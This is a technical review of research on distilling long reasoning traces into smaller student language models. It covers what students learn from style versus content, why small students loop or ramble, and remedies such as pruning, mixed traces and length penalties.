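Li and colleagues conclude that the structure of a trace matters and the content of its steps hardly does. The digit experiment looks like strong support for this, but a short calculation suggests a different reading. If a fraction $c$ of the digits is random, the correct digit appears with probability

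$$(1-c) + \frac{c}{10},$$

and each of the other nine with probability $c/10$. At $c = 0.7$ that is 0.37 for the correct digit and 0.07 for each wrong one. A student that learns these probabilities will still rank the correct digit first, provided it can work out from the problem which digit belongs there. At $c = 1$ all ten digits are equally common and the data teaches the student that numbers are arbitrary. This would explain why the average fell only to 62.0 with 70% of the digits randomised and then collapsed to 2.7. The student could probably still see the content through the noise, which is different from not needing it.

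### Traces that end in a wrong answer

The result on wrong answers has held up in a larger experiment. In *Facts Don't Speak Louder than Words*, Yu, Liang and colleagues (2026) used Qwen3-4B, with its long-reasoning mode off, to write 16 solutions to each of 3,000 maths problems. They trained separate students on the 22,222 correct solutions and the 25,778 incorrect ones. On maths benchmarks, the students trained on incorrect solutions reached 97.7% of the accuracy of those trained on correct solutions.

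On its own training problems, Qwen3-4B-Base improved by 21.5 percentage points after training only on incorrect solutions, compared with 23.3 points after training only on correct ones, so it didn't simply memorise the wrong answers. The variety of problems mattered little. Training on 500 problems with 128 sampled solutions each worked as well as training on 16,000 problems with four each. Students also improved on new problems after training only on ones they could already solve. Yu and colleagues propose that a student mainly learns to organise what it already knows into a long series of steps.

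*Shape of Thought* (2025) gives two reasons why reasoning traces with wrong answers help the student. Such a trace may contain only one mistake among many sound steps, and text from a language model is closer than a human solution to what the student would write itself. The final answer also contributes little to the SFT loss, since it is only a few of the thousands of tokens that the student learns to reproduce.

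### R1's style, written by GPT-4o

In *Style over Substance*, Lippmann and Yang (2025) built imitation reasoning traces. They first analysed 16,710 of R1's successful traces and found an average of 93.5 "pivots" per trace, which are phrases that mark a change of direction, such as "Wait", "Let me check" or "What if". They then prompted GPT-4o, which is not a reasoning model, to write in this style. They instructed it to frame the problem, explore, verify, and combine the results, backtracking as often as necessary.

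Both teachers had up to five attempts at each problem, and Lippmann and Yang kept only correct solutions. Each final dataset had 18,242 traces. They also made a version of the GPT-4o set in which they replaced each final answer with a wrong one, and a version of the R1 set with no traces. The table gives each student's percentage scores on MATH500 (500 competition problems) and AIME 2024.

| Training data | Llama 3.2 3B | Ministral 8B | Qwen2.5 32B |
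|---|---|---|---|
| None | 36.4 / 6.7 | 52.8 / 10.0 | 76.8 / 16.7 |
| Questions and answers only | 40.6 / 6.7 | 56.2 / 13.3 | 78.8 / 20.0 |
| GPT-4o traces, wrong final answers | 48.2 / 10.0 | 62.8 / 20.0 | 80.2 / 26.7 |
| GPT-4o traces | 64.2 / 16.7 | 77.0 / 33.3 | 83.4 / 46.7 |
| R1 traces | 68.4 / 23.3 | 78.2 / 33.3 | 89.0 / 53.3 |

The imitation traces produced most of the gain. GPT-4o itself scored 16.7% on AIME with the same prompt, 30 points below its largest student, so that student can't simply have copied GPT-4o's ability. It more likely learned a way of working that made better use of its own ability. Students trained on R1's traces still scored higher in eight of nine comparisons across three benchmarks and tied in the ninth. R1's traces gave the 32B student a 5.6-point advantage on MATH500, a fair estimate of what R1 contributed beyond a style that GPT-4o could produce on request.

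Lippmann and Yang did not train a student on GPT-4o solutions written without the template, so some of the gain could come from any careful worked solution. Li and colleagues provide a partial check by training Qwen2.5-32B-Instruct on ordinary short solutions from a public dataset, which lowered its MATH500 score from 84.8% to 70.4%. But those solutions were much shorter as well as more linear, so this doesn't isolate the effect of style either.

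Wrong answers did far more damage here than in the other two experiments. They lowered the Llama student's score on MATH500 by 16 points and the Qwen student's score on AIME by 20 points. This is probably because sound reasoning was followed by an answer it didn't support, which trained the students to give answers that didn't follow from their own reasoning. In the other experiments, the wrong answers followed from mistakes in the steps. Lippmann and Yang don't claim that style alone improves reasoning, because the traces were correct up to the final answer.

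### "Wait" and "maybe"

Comparing a distilled student with models trained by RL alone can show what the teacher's traces add. Hu, Lu and colleagues (2025), in *Why Distillation can Outperform Zero-RL*, had R1 attempt all 920 AIME problems from 1983 to 2023 and trained the base model Qwen2.5-32B on the traces, including those for the roughly 15% of problems that R1 got wrong. They compared this student with three models that other groups had trained from the same base by RL alone.

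| | R1 student | DAPO-32B | ORZ-32B | SimpleRL-32B | Base model |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Training problems | 920 | 17,000 | 57,000 | 8,000 | – |
| AIME 2024 | 61.2 | 50.6 | 41.9 | 27.3 | 16.8 |
| AIME 2025 | 50.0 | 32.9 | 33.3 | 10.2 | 8.3 |
| GPQA Diamond (graduate-level science) | 60.0 | 48.7 | 57.7 | 48.4 | 34.9 |
| Tokens per AIME 2024 answer | 13,975 | 7,916 | 10,174 | 1,182 | 1,148 |

The student often wrote "wait", "maybe" and "alternatively", in much the same proportions as R1. These words were almost absent from DAPO-32B's answers, which, like the base model's, tended to set out a plan and work through it in numbered steps. RL seems to have changed how often DAPO-32B used words it already favoured, without introducing words it rarely wrote, as expected from a method that only rewards the model's own attempts.

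Hu, Lu and colleagues argue that this difference in wording reflects a difference in method, and that the method explains the student's higher scores. A solver can't plan the whole solution to a hard competition problem in advance, and so has to try something, notice when it isn't working and switch. They had GPT-4o count how often each model tried a new approach or reflected on its progress. The student did both most often, and higher counts correlated with higher scores across the models.

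Researchers also stopped the student from using any of a list of words that included "wait", "maybe", "but" and "me". Its AIME 2024 score fell from 61.2% to 50.3%, while its score on the easier MATH500 fell only from 93.8% to 91.7%. On AIME 2024, it tried new approaches 4.4 times per answer instead of 7.9. In one case, it switched to Chinese to express its doubts. This suggests that the student had learned a habit of reconsidering and not just the vocabulary.

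The argument is plausible, but GPT-4o's counts were per answer, and the student's answers were also the longest, so some of the link with accuracy may reflect length. Banning words as ordinary as "but" could also hamper any model. The result is compatible with Li and colleagues' finding that a student lost only about three points when it trained on traces without the keywords. A student can apparently learn to change direction without saying "wait", but one that learned to do it with that word does worse when the word is banned.

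#### Features inside the students

Baek and Tegmark (2025), in *Towards Understanding Distilled Reasoning Models*, looked for the same habits inside three of DeepSeek's own students, the Qwen models with 1.5, 7 and 14 billion weights. They used a crosscoder, a network that breaks down the internal activity of two models into one shared list of features. Each feature has a vector in the student, $d_S$, and another in the model it is compared with, $d_0$. The ratio

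$$\frac{\lVert d_S\rVert}{\lVert d_S\rVert + \lVert d_0\rVert}$$

is 0.5 for a feature that both models use equally and close to 1 for one found only in the student. Most features were near 0.5. Among those closest to 1 were a feature that was active when the student doubted its reasoning and another that was active when it checked a calculation.

Baek and Tegmark then switched off features that were stronger in the student and active on words such as "Wait" and "Therefore". The student became much less likely to write those words, while the comparison model hardly changed. Strengthening a single feature could make a student reason at great length about 5 − 1. Strengthening another made it continue the sequence 16, 32, 48 without its usual reconsidering.

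The student's habits can therefore be traced to features inside the model. But the way these features were chosen made a larger effect in the student likely from the start, and the test that switched them off measured the probability of words, not the quality of the reasoning.

### Reasoning length and human reaction times

A person usually takes longer over a harder problem. Hu, Peng and colleagues (2026), in *Hán Dān Xué Bù (Mimicry) or Qīng Chū Yú Lán (Mastery)?*, asked whether R1 and its students do the same. They gave 14 models arithmetic, logic and everyday causal problems for which human reaction times were available. The models were R1, DeepSeek-V3, the six R1 students and an ordinary assistant version of each student's underlying model. If $C_i$ is the number of tokens a model spends on problem $i$ and $T_i$ is the human reaction time, the measure is the correlation

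$$r = \operatorname{corr}(\log C_i,\ \log T_i).$$

The correlation equals 1 if the two logarithms rise together in a straight line and 0 if they have no linear relationship. Because it uses logarithms, going from 100 to 200 tokens counts as much as going from 1,000 to 2,000.

| Models | Average $r$ | Average accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-R1 | 0.64 | 97.2% |
| DeepSeek-V3 | 0.56 | 95.9% |
| Ordinary assistant versions | 0.53 | 85.7% |
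| R1 students | 0.34 | 90.0% |

The students matched R1's overall amount of reasoning fairly well but distributed it differently across problems. They were more accurate than the ordinary assistants, but their effort was less closely related to how difficult humans found each problem. The students' effort across problems had a correlation of 0.32 with R1's, compared with 0.39 for the assistants, although that gap could be due to chance.

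Hu, Peng and colleagues attribute this to SFT, which gives a student no signal about which parts of a trace were worth writing. They also propose that students inflate their answers' length by a constant factor of about 2.44, however hard the problem is. A constant factor can't explain the lower correlation, because $\log(2.44\,C_i) = \log 2.44 + \log C_i$, so multiplying every length by it leaves $r$ unchanged. The factor comes from average token counts divided by accuracy, so it is weak evidence about individual problems.

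The paper also describes the students as falling below their level before distillation, but only the 70B student began as the assistant it is compared with. The other five had no assistant training before distillation and may never have had the scaling they supposedly lost. The comparison also can't show that RL produced R1's higher correlation, because R1 is far larger than any of its students and the comparison includes no small model trained by RL.

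Students do write longer answers when the difference in difficulty is large. In the experiments by Li and colleagues, the starting model wrote an average of 684 tokens per MATH500 problem and 825 per problem on AIME, the harder test. After training on intact traces, it wrote 3,972 and 15,902, about 6 and 19 times as many. *Not All Correct Answers Are Equal* (2025) also reports that students of another reasoning model, AM-Thinking-v1, wrote longer answers to harder tasks. A student may well learn that an olympiad problem needs more work than a school exercise without learning which of two syllogisms is harder.

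### Why style helps more here than in chat

Students can become more capable by copying the style of a teacher's reasoning traces. A student that writes "let me check" will often go on to check, and the result becomes part of the text it uses to produce its answer. Copying the style of ChatGPT's answers mostly did not have this effect, probably because a phrase like "Certainly!" does not help a model recall a fact such as a date.

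This explanation relies on a broad meaning of "style". In the shuffling experiment, the words alone helped little, and the benefit came from steps that built on one another. Shuffling also destroys content, because a calculation makes no sense when it comes before the result it depends on. None of these experiments fully separates the form of a trace from its mathematical content.

The contrast with 2023 is also smaller than it looks, because a student's gain still depends heavily on its starting model. Li and colleagues found that distillation raised a student's accuracy to about what its starting model achieved with 2 to 16 attempts and a perfect judge picking the best. Llama-3.1-8B, which solved under 10% of the olympiad problems in OlympiadBench even with eight attempts, gained little from the traces. In Lippmann and Yang's experiment, R1's traces raised Qwen2.5 32B's score by 36.6 points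 on AIME but by only 7.1 on GPQA Diamond, which also demands scientific knowledge. As with the ChatGPT imitations, the student seems mainly to have learned to make better use of what it already had.

The style of chat answers can also be harmful. *Why does off-model SFT degrade capabilities* argues that training on another model's answers can push a student into a way of reasoning that suits it badly. If style affects ability, developers also have a reason to protect it. *Antidistillation is Cheap* (2026) proposes making a teacher harder to distil by changing how it writes, for example by having it commit to a wrong number, then retract it and start again.

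It remains unclear how far models reach their answers through the reasoning shown in their traces. Valmeekam (2025), in *Beyond Semantics*, trained models from scratch on formal reasoning traces and found that traces unrelated to their problems worked about as well as correct ones. This conflicts with Li and colleagues' finding that swapped steps harmed their student, though that student could already reason in ordinary language and so had an ability that bad traces could damage. Even models trained only on valid solutions can reach correct answers through steps that don't support them. In *Correct Answers, Invalid Traces* (2026), such models gave invalid traces with 0.5% of their correct answers on school maths problems of 15 operations, and with 31.6% on problems of 23.

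## Repetition, overlong reasoning and lost accuracy in small students

Training on a few thousand reasoning traces made Qwen2.5-32B much better at competition maths, but the same amount of training can lower accuracy in a model with one or two billion weights. The small student writes far longer answers and sometimes repeats one paragraph until it reaches its output limit. The teacher's long-winded style explains only part of this, because the teacher rarely gets stuck repeating itself.

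### The drop after the first few thousand traces

In *Through the Valley*, Luo, Li and colleagues (2025) fine-tuned nine ordinary assistants from the Qwen2.5, Llama 3 and Gemma 3 families on sets of 8,000 to 220,000 correct R1 traces for maths problems. The students had 0.5 billion to 14 billion weights. The researchers averaged each student's accuracy over AIME 2024, MATH500 and AMC 2023, an easier US competition.

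After 8,000 traces, accuracy had dropped in all three families. Gemma-3-1B fell from 24% to about 6%, and even Qwen2.5-14B fell from 50% to 45%. With more traces the students improved again, the larger ones sooner. Qwen2.5-14B was well above its starting accuracy after 16,000 traces, and Qwen2.5-1.5B was slightly above its own after 32,000. Qwen2.5-0.5B and Gemma-3-1B never fully recovered. After 220,000 traces, Qwen2.5-0.5B was at 11%, down from 14%, and Gemma-3-1B was at 15%, down from 24%.

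Answers became much longer during the drop and shorter again during the recovery. Luo and colleagues think a student first picks up the surface habits of its teacher's traces. Among the Qwen students, the share of MATH500 answers in which the student reconsidered its own work rose from under 5% to about 75% after training on only 8,000 traces. In the 1.5B and 3B students, those answers were about 2,000 tokens longer than the rest.

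The training settings may account for part of the drop. Luo and colleagues kept the learning rate the same but increased the batch size (the number of examples used for each weight update) with the amount of data, from 8 for the smallest set to 128 for the two largest. Every student therefore went through 3,000 to 4,000 updates, but the updates from 8,000 traces were much noisier, and the student trained on those traces saw each one four times. A student of this size also does not always lose accuracy when trained on this much data. In Lippmann and Yang's experiment, training on 18,242 R1 traces nearly doubled Llama 3.2 3B's score on MATH500.

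The damage can carry over into RL. Luo and colleagues continued training the three smallest Qwen models with a reward for correct answers. Students that had seen 8,000 traces remained less accurate and more long-winded than models trained without SFT, while those that had seen 128,000 improved faster and reached higher accuracy. Even the 0.5B student, which SFT had left below its original level, ended 13% above the baseline. Accuracy right after SFT is therefore a poor measure of how useful the traces were if the developer plans to use RL.

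### Where the size threshold lies

In *Small Models Struggle to Learn from Strong Reasoners*, Li, Yue and colleagues (2025) used a small set of 7,500 maths problems and varied the kind of trace the students were trained on. QwQ-32B-Preview wrote long, reflective traces, and Qwen2.5-32B-Instruct, an ordinary assistant, wrote short solutions. The table gives each student's average score on five maths benchmarks.

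| Student | Long traces | Short traces |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-0.5B | 14.8 | 19.5 |
| Qwen2.5-1.5B | 27.0 | 34.2 |
| Qwen2.5-3B | 40.3 | 43.4 |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 48.9 | 47.2 |
| Qwen2.5-14B | 59.2 | 54.3 |
| Qwen2.5-32B | 73.0 | 59.3 |
| Llama-3.2-1B | 15.8 | 19.5 |
| Llama-3.2-3B | 32.5 | 33.1 |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 35.2 | 31.5 |
| Llama-3.3-70B | 58.2 | 54.3 |

In both families, students with up to 3 billion weights did better when trained on short traces, while those with 7 billion or more did better with long ones. This compares two kinds of training, so it doesn't show that long traces made the small students worse than they were before training.

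Size is probably at least partly a proxy for another factor. Li, Yue and colleagues suspect that small students struggle because they know too little about the subject, and Qwen2.5-Math-1.5B, which had extra training in maths, had a much smaller gap than the general model of the same size. Using a stronger teacher hurt small students less than using longer traces. When the researchers compared solutions by Qwen2.5-72B and Qwen2.5-3B, both ordinary assistants, only students with 1.5 billion weights or fewer learned more from the weaker teacher, and at 1.5 billion the difference was 0.8 points.

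The students were tested with greedy decoding, in which the model always picks the most probable next token. This may also have widened the gap, because it makes small reasoning models repeat themselves far more. Luo and colleagues avoided it for that reason. The threshold is best read as a result about small datasets, since DeepSeek's 1.5B student did learn from long traces, but with about a hundred times as much data and a maths model as its starting point.

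### How slips compound over a long trace

Luo and colleagues blame the lost accuracy on errors that build up as answers get longer. Suppose a student makes a slip with probability $p$ at each step, and any slip spoils the answer. The chance of a clean run over $n$ steps is

$$(1-p)^n.$$

With a per-step error rate $p$ of 1%, the chance of making no mistakes is 82% over 20 steps and 13% over 200. A student that takes ten times as many steps on the same problem is therefore much less likely to get it right, unless the extra steps repair mistakes.

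If the student notices and repairs a fraction $c$ of its slips, the chance of ending without an error becomes

$$\bigl(1-p(1-c)\bigr)^n.$$

| Slips repaired | 20 steps | 200 steps |
|---|---|---|
| None | 82% | 13% |
| Half | 90% | 37% |
| Nine in ten | 98% | 82% |

So a trace ten times as long does as well as the shorter one only if the student repairs about nine slips in ten. Checking can also introduce errors. If the student in the bottom row makes one in every 200 correct steps wrong, its 82% falls to about 30%.

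The formula treats every check as independent of the original mistake, which is generous to small students. Luo and colleagues wrote an arithmetic test in which each problem needs 5 to 15 simple operations, so that neither subject knowledge nor strategy matters. After 8,000 traces, Qwen2.5-7B's accuracy on it fell by 30%, and its average answer grew from about 600 tokens to 3,600. One problem was

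$$(14\times 21\times 38+32+23+31+3)-11+59+71+60 = 11{,}440.$$

Qwen2.5-3B solved this problem in a few lines before training. After training on 8,000 traces, it calculated 11,250 + 50 as 11,290, which is ten too low, and reached a total of 11,430. It then rechecked the sum, made the same mistake and marked the line "Correct". The answer ran to more than 5,000 tokens. This student checks its work constantly but almost never fixes an error, because each check repeats the same calculation. After training on 64,000 traces, it added the last three numbers first, got 190 and reached the right total.

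Slips may not explain the whole drop in accuracy on this test, since an unfinished answer also counts as wrong. If a fifth of Qwen2.5-7B's answers had reached the limit of 16,384 tokens and the others had stayed at 600, the average length would also have been about 3,600 tokens.

#### Errors that add up and errors that grow

Takanami and Pehlevan (2026), in *How Does Chain-of-Thought Supervision Teach Models to Reason?*, worked out mathematically what can happen when a model reasons for more steps than its training examples contain. Their student is a very simple attention model that learns to find the weights in a linear regression by imitating gradient descent, which improves an estimate through many small corrections. At test time, the student keeps applying its learned correction past the length of the teacher's examples.

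Let $z_t$ be the error after $t$ steps, and $b$ a small error that enters at every step. Takanami and Pehlevan distinguish two ways of failing:

- **Accumulation:** $z_{t+1} = z_t + b$. Old errors stay as they are and new ones join them, so $z_t = bt$, and the squared error grows as $t^2$.
- **Amplification:** $z_{t+1} = r z_t + b$, with $r$ greater than 1. Each step also magnifies the existing error, so $z_t = b\,(r^t-1)/(r-1)$, which grows exponentially.

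With $b = 0.01$ and $r = 1.05$, the error after 20 steps is 0.20 under accumulation and 0.33 under amplification, so the two students would be hard to tell apart on a short test. After 200 steps, the errors are 2.0 and about 3,460. In the arithmetic example, the missing ten passed unchanged through the remaining additions, as it would under accumulation. If a later step had been a multiplication, the error would have grown.

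The analysis also predicts a dip in accuracy. When each regression problem comes with few data points, a student with very little training barely uses its current estimate, and its errors accumulate. With somewhat more training, it uses the estimate in the wrong way, and its errors grow exponentially. With still more, it learns the correct update and becomes stable. Small attention models trained in full showed the same worsening and recovery. Takanami and Pehlevan offer this as a possible explanation for the dip in language models, which Ren and colleagues also observed in 2026. The result shows that the amount of training data alone can cause a dip. But nothing in the analysis corresponds to a student's size or to a deliberate check, so it can't explain why Qwen2.5-14B recovers so much sooner than Qwen2.5-0.5B.

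### Loops and reflection without an answer

Some answers never end. Zhang, Huang and colleagues (2025), in *Making Small Language Models Efficient Reasoners*, used GPT-4o-mini to check students' wrong answers on MATH500 for sentences that recurred much more than ten times. The share of wrong answers with such repetition was higher in smaller students, and higher in students of R1 than in those trained on the shorter traces of a Gemini model. In a 1.5B student trained on R1's long traces, over 60% of the wrong answers contained such repetition. One answer used the word "wait" 577 times and repeated one paragraph 180 times.

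Another example shows how a loop can begin. The problem states that log(x²) has the domain x < a or x > b and asks for a + b. The function is defined everywhere except at zero, so a and b are both 0. DeepSeek's 1.5B student correctly excluded zero but then concluded that a had to be negative and b positive, which left the sum undetermined. It returned to the wording of the problem, reached the same point, and repeated the same paragraph until it hit the length limit.

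Yin, Zhao and colleagues (2025), in *Marco-o1 v2*, found similar behaviour outside maths. One student was asked how to tell people that you study computer science without using either word. It soon had material for an answer, such as designing software and solving problems by logical methods, but it kept starting on other angles with "Alternatively" and "Wait", and never answered. Another student, translating a polite Chinese greeting, produced several usable English versions but expressed doubt about each and didn't settle on one.

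Fine-tuning on long reasoning traces can greatly lower a small student's scores on tasks that need little reasoning. Yin and colleagues fine-tuned Llama-3.1-8B on Sky-T1, a public dataset of traces from QwQ. The student's score on MATH fell from 47.0 to 44.0, but its score for following English instructions fell from 76.2 to 31.6. They didn't separate the effect of long traces from that of the dataset's subject matter, so a lack of instruction-following examples could explain some of the drop in instruction following.

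### What comes from the teacher and what from the student

The habit of reconsidering comes from the teacher's traces. Liu, Khandelwal and colleagues (2026) report in *Ministral 3* that the French company Mistral raised its ordinary assistants' scores in maths and science by adding long reasoning traces to their training. The traces also brought backtracking and internal monologue into the models' replies, which the company considered unnatural for a chat model.

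*Wait, Wait, Wait... Why Do Reasoning Models Loop?* (Pipis, Garg and colleagues, 2025) compared students with their teacher on AIME problems, using greedy decoding. An answer counted as a loop if the same passage appeared at least 20 times. OpenThinker3-1.5B looped in 30% of its answers, and its teacher, QwQ-32B, in 4%. A student that had learned its teacher's probabilities exactly would loop no more often than the teacher.

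Pipis and colleagues also took one of the student's answers, cut it off just before the final loop and had the teacher, QwQ-32B, continue it. The teacher made substantial progress without looping, so the preceding text had not made a loop unavoidable.

Their main explanation can be put in numbers. Suppose that at a certain kind of decision the teacher moves forward 70% of the time and goes back over earlier work 30% of the time. Going back looks much the same in every problem, but the right way forward differs. If the student can't tell which of $n$ possible steps is the right one, the SFT loss is lowest when it divides the 70% equally among them. With $p$ for the teacher's probability of going back, the student's probabilities are

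$$P(\text{go back}) = p, \qquad P(\text{each step forward}) = \frac{1-p}{n}.$$

For $n = 5$, each step forward has a probability of 14%, and going back still has 30%. A student that always takes the most probable option will therefore go back every time, although its teacher usually went forward. Pipis and colleagues reproduced this with small models trained from scratch to find paths through a graph.

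The paper describes a second way a student can get stuck in a loop, in which it makes progress but repeats the same mistake whenever it returns to a similar point. On a problem about eight-digit numbers divisible by 22, OpenThinker3-1.5B made an error, ran into a contradiction, started again and repeated the error several times. The model also becomes more confident in repeating text once it has recurred.

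On this account, a loop requires both a teacher whose traces contain an easy move to repeat and a student that repeats it because it hasn't learned the harder ones. Yin and colleagues put more weight on the teacher and write of "bias inheritance", but their own results are evidence against this. They built a second training set using ordinary Qwen and Llama models instead of a reasoning model, prompting for steps such as reflection and double-checking. After SFT on this data, Llama-3.1-8B failed to give a proper answer on only 1.7% of English instruction prompts. They then applied direct preference optimisation (DPO), which trains a model on pairs of a better and a worse answer. The failure rate rose to 90.9%, so a later stage of training had produced the fault without a long-reasoning teacher.

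#### How much size explains

Duan, Pang and colleagues (2026), in *Circular Reasoning*, dispute that either size or distillation matters much. They wrote 700 problems that tend to provoke loops, such as long divisions and logical paradoxes, and found no significant link between looping and a model's scale or whether it was a distilled student. This holds for repeated strings of digits, which ordinary assistants also produce. For repeated sentences, the paper's own figures suggest something more specific:

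| Model | Answers that loop over sentences |
|---|---|
| R1-Distill-Qwen-7B | 44.9% |
| R1-Distill-Qwen-14B | 37.1% |
| R1-Distill-Qwen-32B | 36.0% |
| Qwen2.5 assistants of the same three sizes | under 1% |
| Qwen3-8B | 10.4% |
| R1-0528-Qwen3-8B, a later DeepSeek student | 6.3% |

DeepSeek's original students loop far more than ordinary assistants of the same sizes, but its later student shows that distillation doesn't have to cause looping. Size made only a modest difference among the original students. It made a larger difference in tests with greedy decoding by Pipis and colleagues, where the 1.5B student looped in 76% of its AIME answers and the 32B student in 37%.

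Models also loop more on harder problems. OpenThinker3-1.5B looped on 51% of the hardest AIME problems and 13% of the easiest. Duan and colleagues found that a model typically starts repeating a sentence after it gets stuck, when it writes "But" and "Wait" unusually often and repeats ideas before it repeats words. Larger models get stuck less often, but it still happens. *When Can One Neuron Fix Repetition Loops in LLMs?* (2026) reports persistent loops on a few prompts in models with 26 and 31 billion weights, which doubling the length limit to 8,000 tokens didn't resolve.

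### What the remedies achieved

The simplest remedy is to give a small student fewer long traces. Li, Yue and colleagues mixed one long trace with every four short ones. Qwen2.5-3B trained on this mix averaged 45.9, compared with 43.4 for short traces alone and 40.3 for long ones. Its answers averaged 1,249 tokens, compared with 576 for the short-trace version and 3,385 for the long-trace version, and still included some exploration of alternatives. Half of the gain over long traces came from five extra problems solved on AMC and AIME, so the evidence is weaker than the averages suggest. Llama-3.2-3B scored 2.0 points higher with the mix than with short traces alone.

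Pruning removes the part of a trace that comes after the answer. In *STOP*, Xu, Zhou and colleagues (2026) had DeepSeek's 7B Qwen and 8B Llama students solve 1,000 problems. They kept the correct traces, cut each after its first correct conclusion and fine-tuned the students on the shortened traces. Across three maths benchmarks, answers became 19 to 42% shorter. The Qwen student's accuracy on MATH500 fell from 87.8% to 86.8%, whereas cutting the traces at random points lowered it to 81.8%.

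When Xu and colleagues used traces from a newer version of R1 instead, the Qwen student's accuracy fell to 27.8%, and its answers became 75% longer. Pruning those traces brought accuracy back up to only 54.0%. An unfamiliar style may partly explain the drop, but training also had a limit of 8,192 tokens per example. Any longer trace would have lost its ending, leaving the student with fewer examples of how to stop.

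Knowing when to stop seems to be a weakness of SFT in general. The token that ends an answer appears only once per trace, so it counts for little in the loss. Yet Zhang and colleagues found that students in a loop were often close to stopping. At the end of a repeated block, the end token was among the five most probable in 87.5% of cases. They therefore divided its raw score by a number below 1, which makes a positive score larger, and left the model's weights alone. They also tried RL, with and without a penalty for length. If $\hat r$ is the ordinary reward for accuracy and format, $L$ the length of the answer and $L_{\max}$ the maximum length, the penalised reward was

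$$r = \hat r - 0.1\,\frac{L}{L_{\max}}.$$

These are the results for DeepSeek's 1.5B student on MATH500:

| Remedy | Accuracy | Average tokens |
|---|---|---|
| None | 80.6% | about 5,800 |
| Higher score for the end token | 81.1% | 2,616 |
| RL | 77.2% | 1,929 |
| RL with length penalty | 80.4% | 1,105 |

Cutting four-fifths of the student's text barely reduced its accuracy, but didn't improve it either. Ending a loop saves computing time but doesn't supply the step the student was missing. Raising the temperature, which makes the model choose less probable tokens more often, has a similar limit. Pipis and colleagues found that it removed most loops, but the students still wrote longer answers than their teacher.

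Yin and colleagues repaired most of the damage from DPO. During preference training, they added the SFT loss, softened the preference labels and ignored the opening that the better and worse answers shared. These changes, along with choosing shorter traces, lowered the failure rate on English instructions from 90.9% to 1.9%. Accuracy on MATH returned to 51.0%, about the same as the 51.4% before DPO.

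Plain SFT left Mistral's 3B reasoning model with "lots of repetition and infinite generations", so the company trained it to match the full token probabilities of a larger reasoning model, Magistral Small 1.2. This made the answers less verbose and the later RL more stable, though *Ministral 3* gives no figures for the improvement. The approach is promising because the full probabilities also include the teacher's probability of stopping at each point where it continued.

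## Students that reason worse in another model's style

Large models can also lose accuracy when they train on another model's text, even when the text is ordinary chat answers without long reasoning traces. In May 2026, five researchers reported on LessWrong, an online forum where AI safety researchers often publish early results, that some of their student models became much worse at mathematics after training on everyday prompts. They tested four explanations.

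The students included three Qwen3 assistants with 4 to 235 billion weights, Llama-3.3-70B and DeepSeek-V3.1. The teachers ranged from Llama-3.1-8B to Claude Opus 4.7 and GPT-5.5. Each teacher answered prompts from the Alpaca dataset, and the group trained the students on those answers with LoRA, which freezes a model's weights and trains a small set of added ones. They then gave each student 200 problems from each of four tests: IFEval (following exact instructions), MMLU, MATH-500 and Olympiads (competition problems).

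Scores on IFEval and MMLU mostly held steady, but some students did far worse on MATH-500 and Olympiads. The size of the drop varied a lot between teacher-student pairs. Competition problems take a long chain of steps, whereas an MMLU answer is a single letter, and within MATH-500 scores fell more on the harder problems. Removing the few simple maths problems in Alpaca made no difference, so the students had probably not just copied bad maths.

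### A weaker teacher

A student might pick up from a teacher's prose how capable the teacher is, and imitate that too. To check this, the group fitted a line relating each student's loss to the gap in ability. If $g$ is the student's accuracy minus the teacher's, and $b$ is the slope, the line is

$$\text{loss} = b\,(g + 0.13).$$

Even with a teacher as good as the student ($g = 0$), the predicted loss is $0.13\,b$, and it reaches zero only when the teacher is 13 percentage points better. Qwen students also lost accuracy after training on answers from two stronger models, Opus 4.7 and GPT-5.5.

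So a teacher doesn't have to be weak to harm its students. Weakness may make the harm worse, but the evidence for that comes mostly from the Llama models, which are poor at maths and also tend to harm the students they teach. Without them, the correlation fell to 0.389.

### Improbable text

Another model's answers contain wording to which the student assigns low probability, and training on it might change the weights a lot. The usual measure of how improbable the text is to the student is perplexity, $\exp(L(\theta)/T)$, where $L(\theta)$ is the SFT loss and $T$ the number of tokens. Across the pairs, perplexity was only weakly related to the loss of accuracy. The group also trained students on lists of three-digit numbers written by the teacher. The lists had a higher perplexity than the chat answers but did much less harm.

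The number test is less decisive than it looks. With $q$ for the teacher's probabilities and $p$ for the student's, the average loss per token has two parts:

$$-\sum_a q(a)\log p(a) \;=\; H(q) + \mathrm{KL}(q\,\|\,p).$$

The first part, $H(q)$, is the teacher's unpredictability, which training cannot lower. The second is the distance between teacher and student. A list of nearly random numbers has a high perplexity mainly because of the first part. The test therefore shows that unpredictable text can be fairly harmless, but it gives little evidence about text that is far from what the student would write.

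A follow-up suggests that the distance between the training text and the student's own style does matter. In *Shared SFT Lessons Across Alignment, Model Organisms, and Toy Models*, De la Fuente and Conmy (2026) took answers that GPT-4.1 had written to express a trait, such as concern for animals, and had different models rewrite them. They trained Qwen3.5-4B on each version and tested it on GPQA Diamond, where it had scored about 73% before training. It scored 67 to 69% after training on its own rewrites or those of a larger Qwen model, but 57 to 60% after training on rewrites by GPT-4.1 or Claude Sonnet 5. The less probable the text was under the student model, the more the student's score fell. However, GPT-4.1's rewrites instilled the traits more strongly than the student's own rewrites did.

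In a second experiment, de la Fuente and Conmy trained Qwen3-32B on about 10,000 answers in which Claude Opus reasoned from a philosophy of impermanence. The student's GPQA score fell from about 70% to 48%. Leaving the 5% most surprising tokens out of the loss raised it to 63%. The student assigns low probability to text in an unfamiliar style, so this explanation is hard to separate from the one the LessWrong group prefers.

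### Noise in the weights

The LessWrong group trained students on an even mixture of their own answers, with "mode A" in the prompt, and the teacher's answers, with "mode B". The students were worse at maths in mode B, but in mode A the same weights performed about as well as before. The students had evidently learned a habit tied to the context and still had the ability. If training had simply added noise to the weights, they should have done worse in both modes.

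### An unfamiliar style of reasoning

The group uses "reasoning style" to mean a model's habits in solving problems, including its phrases, the order of its steps and its checks. Qwen models, for instance, lay out their working in mathematical notation and headings, often even in chat. They stopped doing this after training on answers from Llama-3.1-8B, which seldom does it in chat. A model has had RL only in its own style, so it may be bad at reasoning in another model's.

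The strongest evidence is that the loss is easy to reverse. After training students on Llama-3.1-8B's answers, the group briefly trained them on chat answers the students had written before distillation. This usually restored their maths scores quickly, although the chat answers had nothing to do with the tests. Such a small set of chat answers could hardly have retaught them competition maths.

A damaged Qwen student also became more accurate when the group gave it the first part of an answer by the original Qwen. These openings may contain useful steps towards the solution, so the group gave them to Llama models as a comparison. The Llama models improved much more slowly, which suggests that the Qwen student benefited from the style as well as the content.

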